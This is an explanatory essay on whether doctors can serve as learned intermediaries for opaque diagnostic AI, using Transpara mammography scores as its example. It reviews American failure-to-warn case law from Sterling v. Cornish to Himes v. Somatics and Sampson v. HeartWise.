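# Can clinicians serve as informed intermediaries for opaque diagnostic AI?

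## What is a doctor asked to do between a diagnostic AI and a patient?

Diagnostic AI is software, built by machine learning, that detects a disease in a particular patient, names it or estimates how probable it is. A doctor nearly always stands between the software and the patient. Under a long-standing rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks for the patient. Whether this rule suits diagnostic AI is both a legal question about whom the maker must warn and a factual question about whether the doctor can act on the warning. The answers may differ, but both depend on what the doctor has to do.

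*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15,356 women, describes two who had routine screening mammograms in Germany in 2023 or early 2024. Each woman's X-rays went to two radiologists and to Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that marks suspicious regions and scores the whole exam from 1 to 10. The radiologists saw nothing alarming in the images of the first woman, who was 69, but Transpara gave her exam a 10. A panel looked at the images again, and a biopsy confirmed an invasive cancer. The second woman, who was 65, got a very low score from Transpara, but one of her radiologists spotted a mass that turned out to be a triple-negative cancer, one of the more aggressive kinds.

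The German radiologists first read the images without the score. In the United States, ScreenPoint offers Transpara as an aid during the reading, so the radiologist sees the mammogram and the score together and has to decide how much the score should influence their judgment.

### Who knows what along the way

The developer is the company or institution that builds the system and supplies it to others, in this case ScreenPoint. It knows the most about the product in general. It trained version 1.7 on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers, and set the rules that turn a mark on an image into a score. Each suspicious region gets a score from 1 to 100, and in the version that Lehnen and colleagues used, a region scoring 60 or above gave the whole exam a score of 10. ScreenPoint knows nothing about the woman being examined, and little about the clinic's X-ray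 machine or how busy its radiologists are.

The deployer is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the software into use. It chooses the version and, more importantly, what the software is used for. In Germany the software served as a third reader, and its high scores sent women's images to a panel. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, it sorted exams into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and then helped with detection. The deployer is also the only party well placed to measure how well the tool performs on the deployer's own patients. It is uncertain how thoroughly hospitals do this. ASTP (2025), the federal health-technology office, found in a survey that most hospitals checked models that work from patient records, a different kind of product, for accuracy and bias, but fewer checked all or most of their models.

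The software gives the radiologist a short output. ScreenPoint's entry in the federal device database, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2024), lists the locations of suspicious regions, a score for each and a score for the exam, with a caution against basing decisions about a patient's care on the analysis alone. Software like this, which gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care, is called clinical decision support. It lacks the woman's history, which the radiologist has, and may also lack her earlier mammograms. Version 1.7.1 of Transpara did not take those into account, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*. A radiologist can also order an ultrasound.

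Physicians receive little training in how to use such output. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) included 1,692 physicians, and 27% of those who answered the question had received no AI training from any source. Of those with some training, 11% had received "a lot of" it.

The patient is the last to be informed and generally knows the least. She may learn that a doctor wants more images, but she will learn that software played a part in that decision only if somebody tells her.

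### What a score of 10 means

Developers usually describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women, measured both for radiologists working with Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with standard double reading, and a specificity of 98.5% for both.

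Lehnen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.7% for the software alone and 76.5% for the average single radiologist. Both figures are somewhat too high, because they are calculated from only the 115 cancers that the software or a radiologist found, not any that all of them missed. The Swedish trial is a stricter test because it also counted cancers that surfaced after screening.

The radiologist's immediate question is how likely this woman is to have cancer. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, not the sensitivity or specificity. In the German study, 102 of the 1,223 women who scored 10 had cancer, or 8.3%.

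The figure is low even though the program caught most of the cancers, because healthy women far outnumbered women with cancer. Out of every 1,000 women, about 7.5 had cancer, and the software flagged 6.6 of them. It also flagged about 7.4% of the healthy women, or about 73, so 6.6 of the roughly 80 flagged women had the disease. In a clinic where 75 women in 1,000 had cancer, the positive predictive value would rise to about 49% if the software's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A score of 10 would mean something quite different there, and the radiologist needs local figures to interpret it.

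The scale can also badly mislead anyone who takes a 10 to mean near certainty. ScreenPoint calibrates it so that roughly a tenth of exams get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, an economic study of the program. A 10 therefore means only that an exam is in approximately the top tenth.

### Why the radiologist cannot see behind the score

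A system is opaque when its user cannot find out why it gave a particular output. The cause may be trade secrecy, missing documentation or complexity, and it determines how much disclosure helps. Disclosure can remove secrecy, but it can fill gaps in documentation only after someone has taken the necessary measurements. If a system is opaque because it is complex, disclosure mostly leaves it opaque.

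Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that passes an image through many layers of numerical weights. Even if ScreenPoint published every weight, the radiologist still wouldn't know why this woman scored 10. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) put an imitation tumour inside an artificial breast and X-rayed it five times at each of many machine settings. At typical clinical settings the tumour's score ranged from 33 to 56, although nothing had changed between exposures. Radiologists at the same hospital considered the imitation tumour highly suspicious and would have recalled a patient who had it. The images did little to explain the spread in scores.

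The experiment used one artificial breast, so it cannot establish an error rate for real patients. But it shows that disclosure can still be useful when a system is too complex to follow. ScreenPoint cannot give radiologists a reason that nobody knows, but it could tell them how much scores vary when the same breast is imaged twice.

Secrecy is a simpler problem because the information exists but the developer withholds it. Lehnen and colleagues note that the detailed training data are proprietary. Alström and colleagues, citing a personal communication, report that a "proprietary look-up-table" converts the highest region score into the exam score. Sometimes the software just doesn't display a number. In the study of version 1.7.1, researchers could not get exact scores for lesions in the low-risk band. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives a starker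 example from bone-marrow samples, in which a model puts a cell at 52% one type and 48% another. The pathologist sees only the more likely type, although an interface could easily show both figures.

The cause of opacity that a disclosure rule is most likely to overlook is missing documentation. Gitau points out that experts often disagree about borderline cells. If a developer settles the disagreement by majority vote and keeps only the result, the training data contain a definite answer even though the experts disagreed. The developer can't be made to disclose that disagreement later, because no one recorded it. Likewise, no one can disclose a tool's accuracy at a hospital that never measured it. In these cases, a duty to test and keep records has to come before any duty to disclose.

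### The three tasks of an intermediary

To be a real intermediary, a doctor has to know the AI's general risks, judge whether a particular output is right for the patient, and tell the patient what matters. A doctor can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

General risks are the part that most resembles a drug label. For Transpara, a useful label might include the 8.3% and the fact that the software scored 13 of the 115 German cancers below 10. It might also describe the pattern in the misses. The software flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist caught half. It flagged only 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers, while the average radiologist caught 10. The groups are small, and the triple-negative gap could be due to chance. Still, someone can write this information down and a radiologist can learn it, so better disclosure plainly helps with general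 risks.

Judging the individual output is harder. A radiologist can know the 8.3% figure and still not know whether a particular woman is the one in twelve. The German figures are fairly encouraging about what doctors can do with a flag. Of the 1,223 women who scored 10, the panel recalled 424 for further tests, and that group included all 102 of the confirmed cancers among the 1,223. The doctors overrode the software in the other 799 cases.

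This evidence has limits. The women whose flags the panel dismissed did not have biopsies, so any cancer among them would have been found only later. The panel had three members, whereas an American radiologist usually reads alone. The German doctors had also formed a view before they saw the score, and a doctor who sees it from the start may rely on it too much, which researchers call automation bias. Low scores are more worrying, because a low score doesn't trigger a panel review. The 65-year-old's cancer was found because a radiologist was reading her images independently.

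Hospitals tend to describe the doctor's role in terms of authority. In the University of Miami's *Studying Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening*, Jose Net, a radiologist working on PRISM, an American trial of Transpara, says that "our skilled radiologists will always have the final say". PRISM will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five states, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. No one seriously disputes that radiologists should have the final say, but whether they have the means to use it well is a separate, empirical question.

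A woman called back after a score of 10 might want to know that eleven of twelve such flags in Germany were false alarms, or that software prompted the call. Doctors do not seem to regard disclosure rules as pressing. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, clear liability rules came first and requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. Patients seem fairly relaxed about the technology. HealthDay (2026) reports a survey of 924 people at breast imaging clinics in which 74% accepted AI, alone or as a second reader, but accepting AI does not mean they understand what it contributed to their own results.

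### Images, records and language models

Mammography is an easier case for the doctor, because the radiologist can look at the same image that the software analysed. Most AI products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also read images or do something close to it. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the total, and at least 44 were for mammography. The count includes updated versions of the same product, and some radiology entries only process or manage images. About 96% of the authorisations came through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

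Authorisation is a poor guide to actual use, as Lee and Youn themselves warn. The best recent figure for breast imaging comes from a survey of 215 Society of Breast Imaging members, about 47% of whom had adopted cancer-detection AI (AuntMinnie, *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*).

Risk scores built on patient records give the doctor less to check because there is no image to re-read. Such a score might estimate a patient's chance of deteriorating on the ward or returning after discharge. The doctor can examine the patient and check that the record is correct, but the predicted event has not happened yet. These tools are still common. ASTP found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The figure overstates diagnostic use because it includes billing and scheduling software, although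 predicting risks for inpatients was the most common purpose. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* puts adoption at 86% for hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% for independent ones. Four in five hospitals used models from the company that supplies their records software, so in those cases that company is also the AI's developer.

The FDA does not review some of this software, because Congress excluded certain clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. One condition of the exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). It seems hard for an opaque score to meet that condition.

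Language models, which answer typed questions in prose, are the newest kind of diagnostic AI, and regulators have the least settled view of them. As of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, which includes language models. In October, the FDA was still collecting comments on how to regulate such devices. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of doctors already used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. The survey does not separate language models from other diagnostic tools, so 17% is at best an upper limit on the share of doctors using them for diagnosis. It also found that 71% of physicians worry about patient privacy when a tool comes from outside their institution, compared with 42%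 when the institution provides it. When a doctor consults an outside tool, the hospital has neither deployed it nor tested it on its own patients.

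## Why may a manufacturer warn the doctor and not the patient?

Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer may warn the doctor instead of the patient. The rule limits failure-to-warn claims, in which a patient alleges that a product caused harm because its maker gave inadequate warnings or instructions. State law governs these claims, so the details vary.

### What the patient has to prove

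Justice Groban (2024), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, set out the state's version of the rule. The patient must identify a risk that the manufacturer had a duty to warn about, which excludes remote and speculative risks and risks that doctors already know about. She must also show that the warning was inadequate or missing. For negligence, she must prove that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the manufacturer failed to warn adequately of a risk that it knew about or could have discovered from the best science of the day.

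The patient must then prove causation. She has to show that the product can cause the injury, that it caused hers, and that the missing warning led to her using it. On the last point, a jury has to work out what people would have done if the manufacturer had given the warning.

Warnings about ordinary consumer products are meant for the user, but those about prescription drugs and many medical devices are meant for the doctor. If the manufacturer warns the doctor adequately and the doctor doesn't tell the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer.

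Michelle Himes argued that Somatics, which makes machines for electroconvulsive therapy, should have warned her directly about the risk of permanent memory loss because it had failed to warn her doctor. The court disagreed. A manufacturer that fails to warn the doctor has breached its duty, and the patient can sue over that breach, but the manufacturer still has no duty to warn the patient directly. The patient still has to show what a proper warning to her doctor would have changed.

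### How the rule got its name

In 1948, a New York court accepted the defence that a manufacturer may warn the doctor instead of the patient. The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeal in the Eighth Circuit that the manufacturer lost. Later courts usually date the case to 1966.

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, Sterling's brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her retinas. The first medical article on the side effect appeared in October 1959, almost a year after she started. In 1960, Sterling revised the product card it gave to doctors, but the jury could have found from the testimony that doctors seldom looked at such cards. Sterling wrote to all doctors about the danger in January 1963, a month after she stopped taking the drug. The jury awarded her $110,000, which the trial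 court reduced to $80,000.

Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would suffer. Makers of over-the-counter products had won cases on that ground, partly because a warning on a package helps only buyers who already know about their allergy. The Eighth Circuit replied that a prescription drug is different because a doctor stands between manufacturer and buyer as "a learned intermediary". A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them and has a good chance of avoiding an injury that develops slowly. The phrase therefore entered the law as a reason to make manufacturers warn about more risks.

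Nobody could predict which patients would react badly to Aralen, so the court relied on the doctor's ability to notice a bad reaction later. It also refused to let Sterling blame Cornish's doctors for neglecting the medical literature. If Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

### Polio vaccine without a doctor

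The next cases concerned patients who had no doctor to weigh the risk for them. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Within thirty days Davis showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down.

Six months earlier the Surgeon General had reported a risk of less than one case per million doses, concentrated among adults. Wyeth packed excerpts from the report with each hundred-dose bottle, and its salesman told the local medical society about the risk. The pharmacist did not read the insert, and nobody told Davis about it.

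In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, Judge Merrill (1968) compared the vaccine's one-in-a-million risk with the risk of going without the vaccine. The Surgeon General expected about 0.9 natural cases per million adults in 1962, so Davis was in roughly as much danger from the vaccine as from the disease. Although both risks were small, he had a real choice to make and didn't know it.

Merrill wrote that a warning to the doctor is ordinarily enough, because the decision is a medical one that depends on knowledge of the patient. At the clinics, however, no doctor had weighed the risks for anyone in the queue. Wyeth had helped to organise the clinics and knew that the warning was not reaching patients. In Merrill's view, it should have warned people itself, perhaps with posters or a form to sign, or obliged the medical society to warn them.

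In 1974, the Fifth Circuit decided a similar case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations* describes a county clinic where a nurse gave the vaccine with no physician present. She had read the package circular but did not pass on the warning. The court followed Merrill's reasoning and upheld a jury verdict against Wyeth. A Cato Institute article later argued that such rulings threatened public health for the sake of a few badly injured plaintiffs.

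Although Wyeth lost, judges still quote *Reyes* for its defence of the rule, as the Alabama Supreme Court did in 2022 in *Mark Blackburn v. Shire U.S., Inc., and Shire, LLC*. The defence is that prescription drugs are complex and their effects vary, and the doctor, who knows both the drug's tendencies and the patient's weaknesses, can make "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". In *Reyes*, nobody at the county clinic had made such a judgment.

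### What the doctor is supposed to add

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later put the rule and its limit into section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts often adopt its wording. Under section 6(d), a manufacturer must give reasonable warnings or instructions about foreseeable risks to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following them. It must warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will be unable to do so. The test is whether the doctor can reduce the risk, so a medical licence alone does not satisfy it.

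Courts usually justify the rule on the grounds that the doctor has the expertise, knows the patient and makes the choice. On expertise, California's courts have long held that patients cannot evaluate highly technical information and might be frightened by it into refusing life-saving treatment. The second ground comes from *Reyes*. The third rests partly on federal law, which lets patients get prescription drugs only through a doctor or another qualified professional. Washington's supreme court added in 1978 that doctors must inform themselves about the products they use and exercise independent judgment.

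The rule applies even when a doctor cannot foresee which patient a drug will hurt. In *Stone v. Smith, Kline & French Laboratories*, a 1984 case that the Alabama Supreme Court revisited in *Blackburn*, a woman developed jaundice after taking Thorazine. She conceded that her doctor had been warned about jaundice but argued that the warning was useless because no doctor could tell which patients would get it. The court rejected this argument because the doctor could still weigh a known danger against the benefit to this patient. *Stone* makes it hard to argue that the rule fails whenever harm is unpredictable, an argument that also comes up with opaque software.

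The New Jersey Supreme Court's official summary of *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (O'Hern, 1999) lists four premises for the rule: reluctance to undermine the relationship between doctor and patient, no need for the patient's informed consent, manufacturers' inability to communicate with patients, and the complexity of the subject. By 1999 the second premise was plainly out of date, and the third no longer held because manufacturers could reach patients through television.

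### Advertising and the revolt in West Virginia

*Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive made of six hormone capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's upper arm. The plaintiffs said Wyeth began promoting it in 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience and mentioning no dangers. They cited one study in which 33% of women had difficulty with removal and 40% had pain, and another in which 52% of physicians reported complications. The lower courts dismissed the claims because a doctor still had to decide whether Norplant suited each woman. In reviewing the dismissal, the supreme court had to take the women's account as true.

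The majority held that a manufacturer that advertises a prescription drug directly to patients can be liable to them if the advertising fails to warn adequately. If the manufacturer's warnings comply with FDA rules, a court will presume they are adequate unless the patient proves otherwise. Doctors still have their own duty to warn, and a jury can divide responsibility between doctor and manufacturer. Two justices dissented, arguing that New Jersey's legislature had already written the learned-intermediary rule into its product liability statute.

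Courts had already recognised exceptions, chiefly for mass immunisation and family planning, where doctors arguably play a somewhat smaller part in the prescription, according to FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*. Advertising is harder to fit into that pattern, since a woman who asks for Norplant because of a magazine advertisement still has a doctor who can examine her and refuse. Few courts followed New Jersey in making an exception for advertising, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to do so in 2012.

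West Virginia's highest court went further in 2007 and refused to adopt the rule at all, in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl*. Pfotenhauer, in *State v. Karl*, recounts that a Dr Wilson prescribed the drug Propulsid to a Mrs Gellner, who died three days later. Her estate sued the manufacturer, Janssen, which replied that it had warned Dr Wilson. Chief Justice Davis (2007) wrote that the court made its decision after considering the rule in light of the current drug industry and relationships between doctors and patients.

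*State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* was decided three to two, with four opinions, according to Bexis (2007), a blogger on drug and device law. Maynard (2007) imagined a small-town doctor who prescribes a heavily advertised drug and then faces the injured patient's lawsuit without the manufacturer. The worry is fair, but it applies only where the manufacturer has warned the doctor adequately, because otherwise the manufacturer can still be liable under the rule. Starcher (2007) called the rule bad public policy. A dissent at the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2007) defended the rule, with the Restatement's exceptions, and complained that the majority had dismissed the rule's rationales as "largely outdated and unpersuasive" without much argument.

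The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* rightly criticized the court for relying on consumer advertising in a case where none was at issue. Insure Reinsure's *West Virginia Rejects the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007) counted twenty-two other states whose highest courts had not adopted the rule, but that count can exaggerate the opposition, because some of those courts may never have been asked to adopt it.

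In a 2014 federal case before Judge Goodwin, Boston Scientific tried to limit *Karl*, arguing that the decision covered only drug makers and companies that advertise to consumers, not makers of medical devices. In 2016 the West Virginia legislature wrote the learned-intermediary rule into state law for both prescription drugs and medical devices.

### The hospital that bought the robot

Other courts have kept the rule but changed a manufacturer's duties under it or alongside it. Courts in Washington changed who must be warned.

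In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate at Harrison Medical Center with the da Vinci System, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor was his first unsupervised robotic patient.

Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such operations. Bildsten did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall. He survived but had kidney and breathing failure, incontinence, and nerve and muscle damage, and he died about four years later.

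The surgeon and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. Under the ordinary rule, that finding should have ended the case. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens (2017) ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital.

Owens relied partly on the text of Washington's product liability act, which treats a product as unsafe if adequate warnings do not come "with the product", and the hospital was the purchaser. She also had a practical argument, that a hospital needs to know a device's risks to set a sensible threshold for letting surgeons use it. Harrison decided which surgeons could use the robot, and it cleared them after two supervised operations. Tacoma General required three and Swedish Medical Center four, while experts testified that surgeons gain confidence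 only after 150 to 250. Warning the surgeon is not enough, because surgeons have no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital. Owens compared Intuitive to an aircraft manufacturer that gives the manual to the pilots and not to the airline.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital, but dissented because she thought it owed that duty to the hospital, not to Taylor, so Harrison could sue if Intuitive breached it. This seems the strongest objection to the decision. Owens explained well why a warning to the hospital protects patients, but less clearly why a patient can sue when the hospital doesn't get one. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. Even the state's hospital association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best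 position to decide which procedure a patient should have.

Taylor's widow could still lose after the ruling, because Owens also held that a jury could treat Bildsten's own negligence as a superseding cause, one that cuts off the manufacturer's liability. Bildsten had received very specific warnings and operated anyway, whereas Cornish's doctors had arguably missed a warning that Sterling failed to deliver properly. The court also applied strict liability to inadequate warnings about such devices, which favoured patients because a plaintiff need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The duty to the hospital rests on the wording of Washington's statute, so courts elsewhere would need their own grounds for adopting it.

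### A warning that includes what to do

Mark Blackburn's doctor, Dr Dino Ferrante, knew that Lialda could damage the kidneys. He prescribed the drug, an anti-inflammatory made by Shire, for Blackburn's Crohn's disease. The label listed this risk and recommended testing kidney function before treatment and "periodically" during it. After 12 to 16 months on the drug, Blackburn had irreversible kidney scarring and about 20% of normal kidney function, and he needed a transplant.

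Blackburn complained about the word "periodically", which Ferrante took to mean once a year. In Britain, the label of a drug with the same active ingredient recommended a test every three months for the first year, and another label recommended one after 14 days and then every four weeks for twelve weeks. Ferrante testified that he would have followed instructions like these. Blackburn's expert thought that doctors could have detected the disease at least six months earlier, and possibly by August 2014, when stopping the drug would have left him with normal or nearly normal kidneys.

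Shire replied that once it had named the risk, managing it was the doctor's job. A federal appeals court asked the Alabama Supreme Court whether this was correct under state law. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that a duty to warn can include instructions for reducing the risk.

The court reasoned mainly that doctors also learn from monitoring advice how serious a danger is. At oral argument, Shire maintained that if two drugs caused the same side effect, one quickly and the other very slowly, the manufacturer would only have to list the side effect for each. A doctor reading those labels could not tell that one patient needed a blood test much sooner than the other. The court was also unpersuaded that detailed instructions intrude on medical practice. Shire's label already recommended tests, and doctors could depart from a precise schedule as freely as from a vague one. Ferrante,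 for example, had prescribed Lialda for a disease that the FDA had not approved it to treat.

Justice Sellers, dissenting, feared that doctors would have to choose between a manufacturer's schedule and their own knowledge of the patient, and that manufacturers would become something like medical providers. This could happen if courts treated every instruction as binding, but the majority expressly left doctors free to depart from the instructions.

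The decision also changed what Blackburn had to prove. In an earlier case, the same court had said that a patient must show that the doctor would not have prescribed the drug. That requirement makes no sense when the complaint is about monitoring, which is meant to make the drug safer to use. Blackburn could instead show that Ferrante would still have prescribed Lialda but tested him more often. The justices did not decide whether doctors agree on how often to test, or whether federal drug law blocks the claim.

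### A patient who might have said no

Michelle Himes's case raised the same problem from the patient's side. Her doctors had tried at least nine drugs for her severe depression, and she had been in hospital several times. Dr Raymond Fidaleo then gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure by passing a brief current through the head. She said that she was warned only of short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia.

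Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks, and the federal trial court ruled for Somatics on that basis. If only the doctor's decision counts, the patient's claim fails whenever the doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway.

The California Supreme Court rejected that approach. A patient can prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor had still recommended it. Groban reasoned that the rule exists so that a doctor can help the patient make an informed choice. If the patient's decision didn't matter, California's informed consent law would have no purpose.

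This test is hard for patients to meet. A patient cannot win just by testifying that she would have refused the treatment, because hindsight makes such testimony unreliable. A court must also consider how ill she was, what alternatives she had already tried, how established the treatment was and what her doctor would have told her about its benefits. Somatics argued that no prudent person in Himes's condition would refuse a last resort. The court left that question to the federal judges, but conceded that such a refusal may well be rare. The test would presumably be easier to meet for a patient deciding on elective treatment.

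Alabama and California no longer treat the decision to prescribe as the only one that matters, but their tests differ. In *Blackburn*, the justices focused on how the warning would have changed the doctor's treatment. Under *Himes*, a claim can succeed even if the doctor's treatment advice would have stayed the same, provided the doctor would have told the patient more.

Both approaches assume that the doctor would have learned of the warning. Ferrante admitted that he had not read the Lialda label, and the federal appeals court accepted that he might have skipped it because he already knew what was in it. Somatics claimed that Fidaleo had never read any of the material it sent him, and that a better warning would therefore have made no difference. Groban declined to decide whether an unread warning breaks the chain of causation.

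## Does the learned-intermediary rule fit diagnostic software?

The learned-intermediary rule developed for drugs and physical devices. A court has to decide whether diagnostic software is a product before applying the rule to it, because product liability law covers only products. A patient who sues over a product can rely on strict liability, but if the software is a service, she has to prove negligence, and the developer can argue that it never owed her a duty of care.

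### Is software a product?

Courts traditionally did not treat software as a product. The usual reasons, according to Lanphear's *AI Enters the Exam Room*, are that software is intangible, companies often license it or give it away instead of selling it, and its failures resemble poor service more than manufacturing defects. In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) found support both for and against treating software as a product. Commercial and tax law treat it as a good, but the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property, and courts disagree about whether data qualify.

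Recent changes in how courts classify software have come from cases about apps. In 2023 a federal court in California examined the features of several social media platforms one at a time, asking whether each resembled something tangible. It allowed design claims about parental controls and the algorithmic delivery of content to proceed. A year later a federal court in Florida treated the whole dating app Grindr as a product because the company had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. Lanphear, who writes for defence lawyers, objects that books and newspapers fit that description too. Other courts allow claims about how software works but dismiss claims about the ideas it expresses.

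In May 2025, the Florida court that had decided the Grindr case held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that an AI chatbot can be a product in a design claim, regardless of the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal court could review the ruling (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*). A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products, but Lanphear does not expect it to pass.

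Diagnostic AI should be easier to classify as a product than a dating app. The FDA authorises much of it as a medical device, and a cancer score is hard to describe as expressing an idea. Still, lawyers do not consider the question settled. Sexton's *The New Frontier* (2024) identified product status under state statutes as the main question about AI devices, and Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) still lists it as unresolved.

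A developer that persuades a court that its software is a service escapes strict liability, but it also weakens its claim to the learned-intermediary defence, which courts created for prescription products. A case from Alabama suggests that the developer may not need that defence.

### A normal result in Albertville

Lowell Sampson died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, aged 56, and his family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 his son Joshua, 29, went to the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville, which his sister, a nurse, had recommended. The clinic's owners, Dr Nixon and Dr Saylor, were family doctors who licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

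The clinic's staff gave Joshua the full battery of up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Austin. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which compared each result with screening protocols and labelled it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report before it went back to the clinic.

The report listed the measurements from Joshua's heart ultrasound as normal. HeartWise had apparently never received the images, and Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film while Joshua was alive. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Joshua and his mother. His mother remembered the nurse telling him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease in which the heart muscle thickens, and concluded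 that it had fatally disturbed his heart rhythm.

His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors, and the trial court ruled against her on every claim. The Alabama Supreme Court revived part of her case in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023).

Alicia's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The company compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. Alicia compared HeartWise to a vending-machine distributor that the same court had held responsible after one of its machines electrocuted a child, because such an injury was foreseeable. Justice Mendheim agreed that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably hurt a patient. But under its contract with the clinic, HeartWise could make such a mistake only by entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, and Alicia had alleged neither. She had accused the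 company of misreading the tests, missing the diagnosis and failing to send Joshua to a cardiologist, but the doctors were responsible for interpretation, diagnosis and referral. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but she had not said so in her complaint and none of her experts had testified to it.

Testimony from her own cardiologist, Dr Joseph Salloum, made her case harder. He said the program suited people in their fifties. It looked for diseased neck arteries and swollen abdominal aortas, which are almost unknown at 29. In his view, the clinic should never have put Joshua through it. He said expressly that he was not criticising HeartWise.

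The fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising survived. Joshua's mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website together before he went to the clinic. She could not say what he had read, and she thought he would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone. The majority found this evidence somewhat contradictory but sufficient for a jury. One justice disagreed, pointing out that Joshua had written "Sister" on a form asking how he had heard of the clinic and had left the internet box blank. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it contributed to his death, because HeartWise had not raised either point in the trial court. The court rejected the fraud claim against the clinic because Joshua saw its sign and brochures only after he had arrived for his appointment.

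Alicia's negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors also survived, because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it.

### What the court did not decide

*Sampson* has limited value as a precedent for AI because the software in that case was rule-based. It sorted measurements according to protocols that Dr Jay Cohn had developed, and a person with those protocols could presumably have worked out why a measurement counted as normal. HeartWise kept the software proprietary, so the clinic may still have found it opaque, but because of secrecy rather than complexity.

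The justices never mentioned the learned-intermediary rule, although the same court had discussed it at length a year earlier in *Blackburn*, the case about kidney tests. Alicia did allege that the defendants had not told Joshua about the limits of the testing, which resembled a failure-to-warn claim, but the majority did not analyse that allegation separately.

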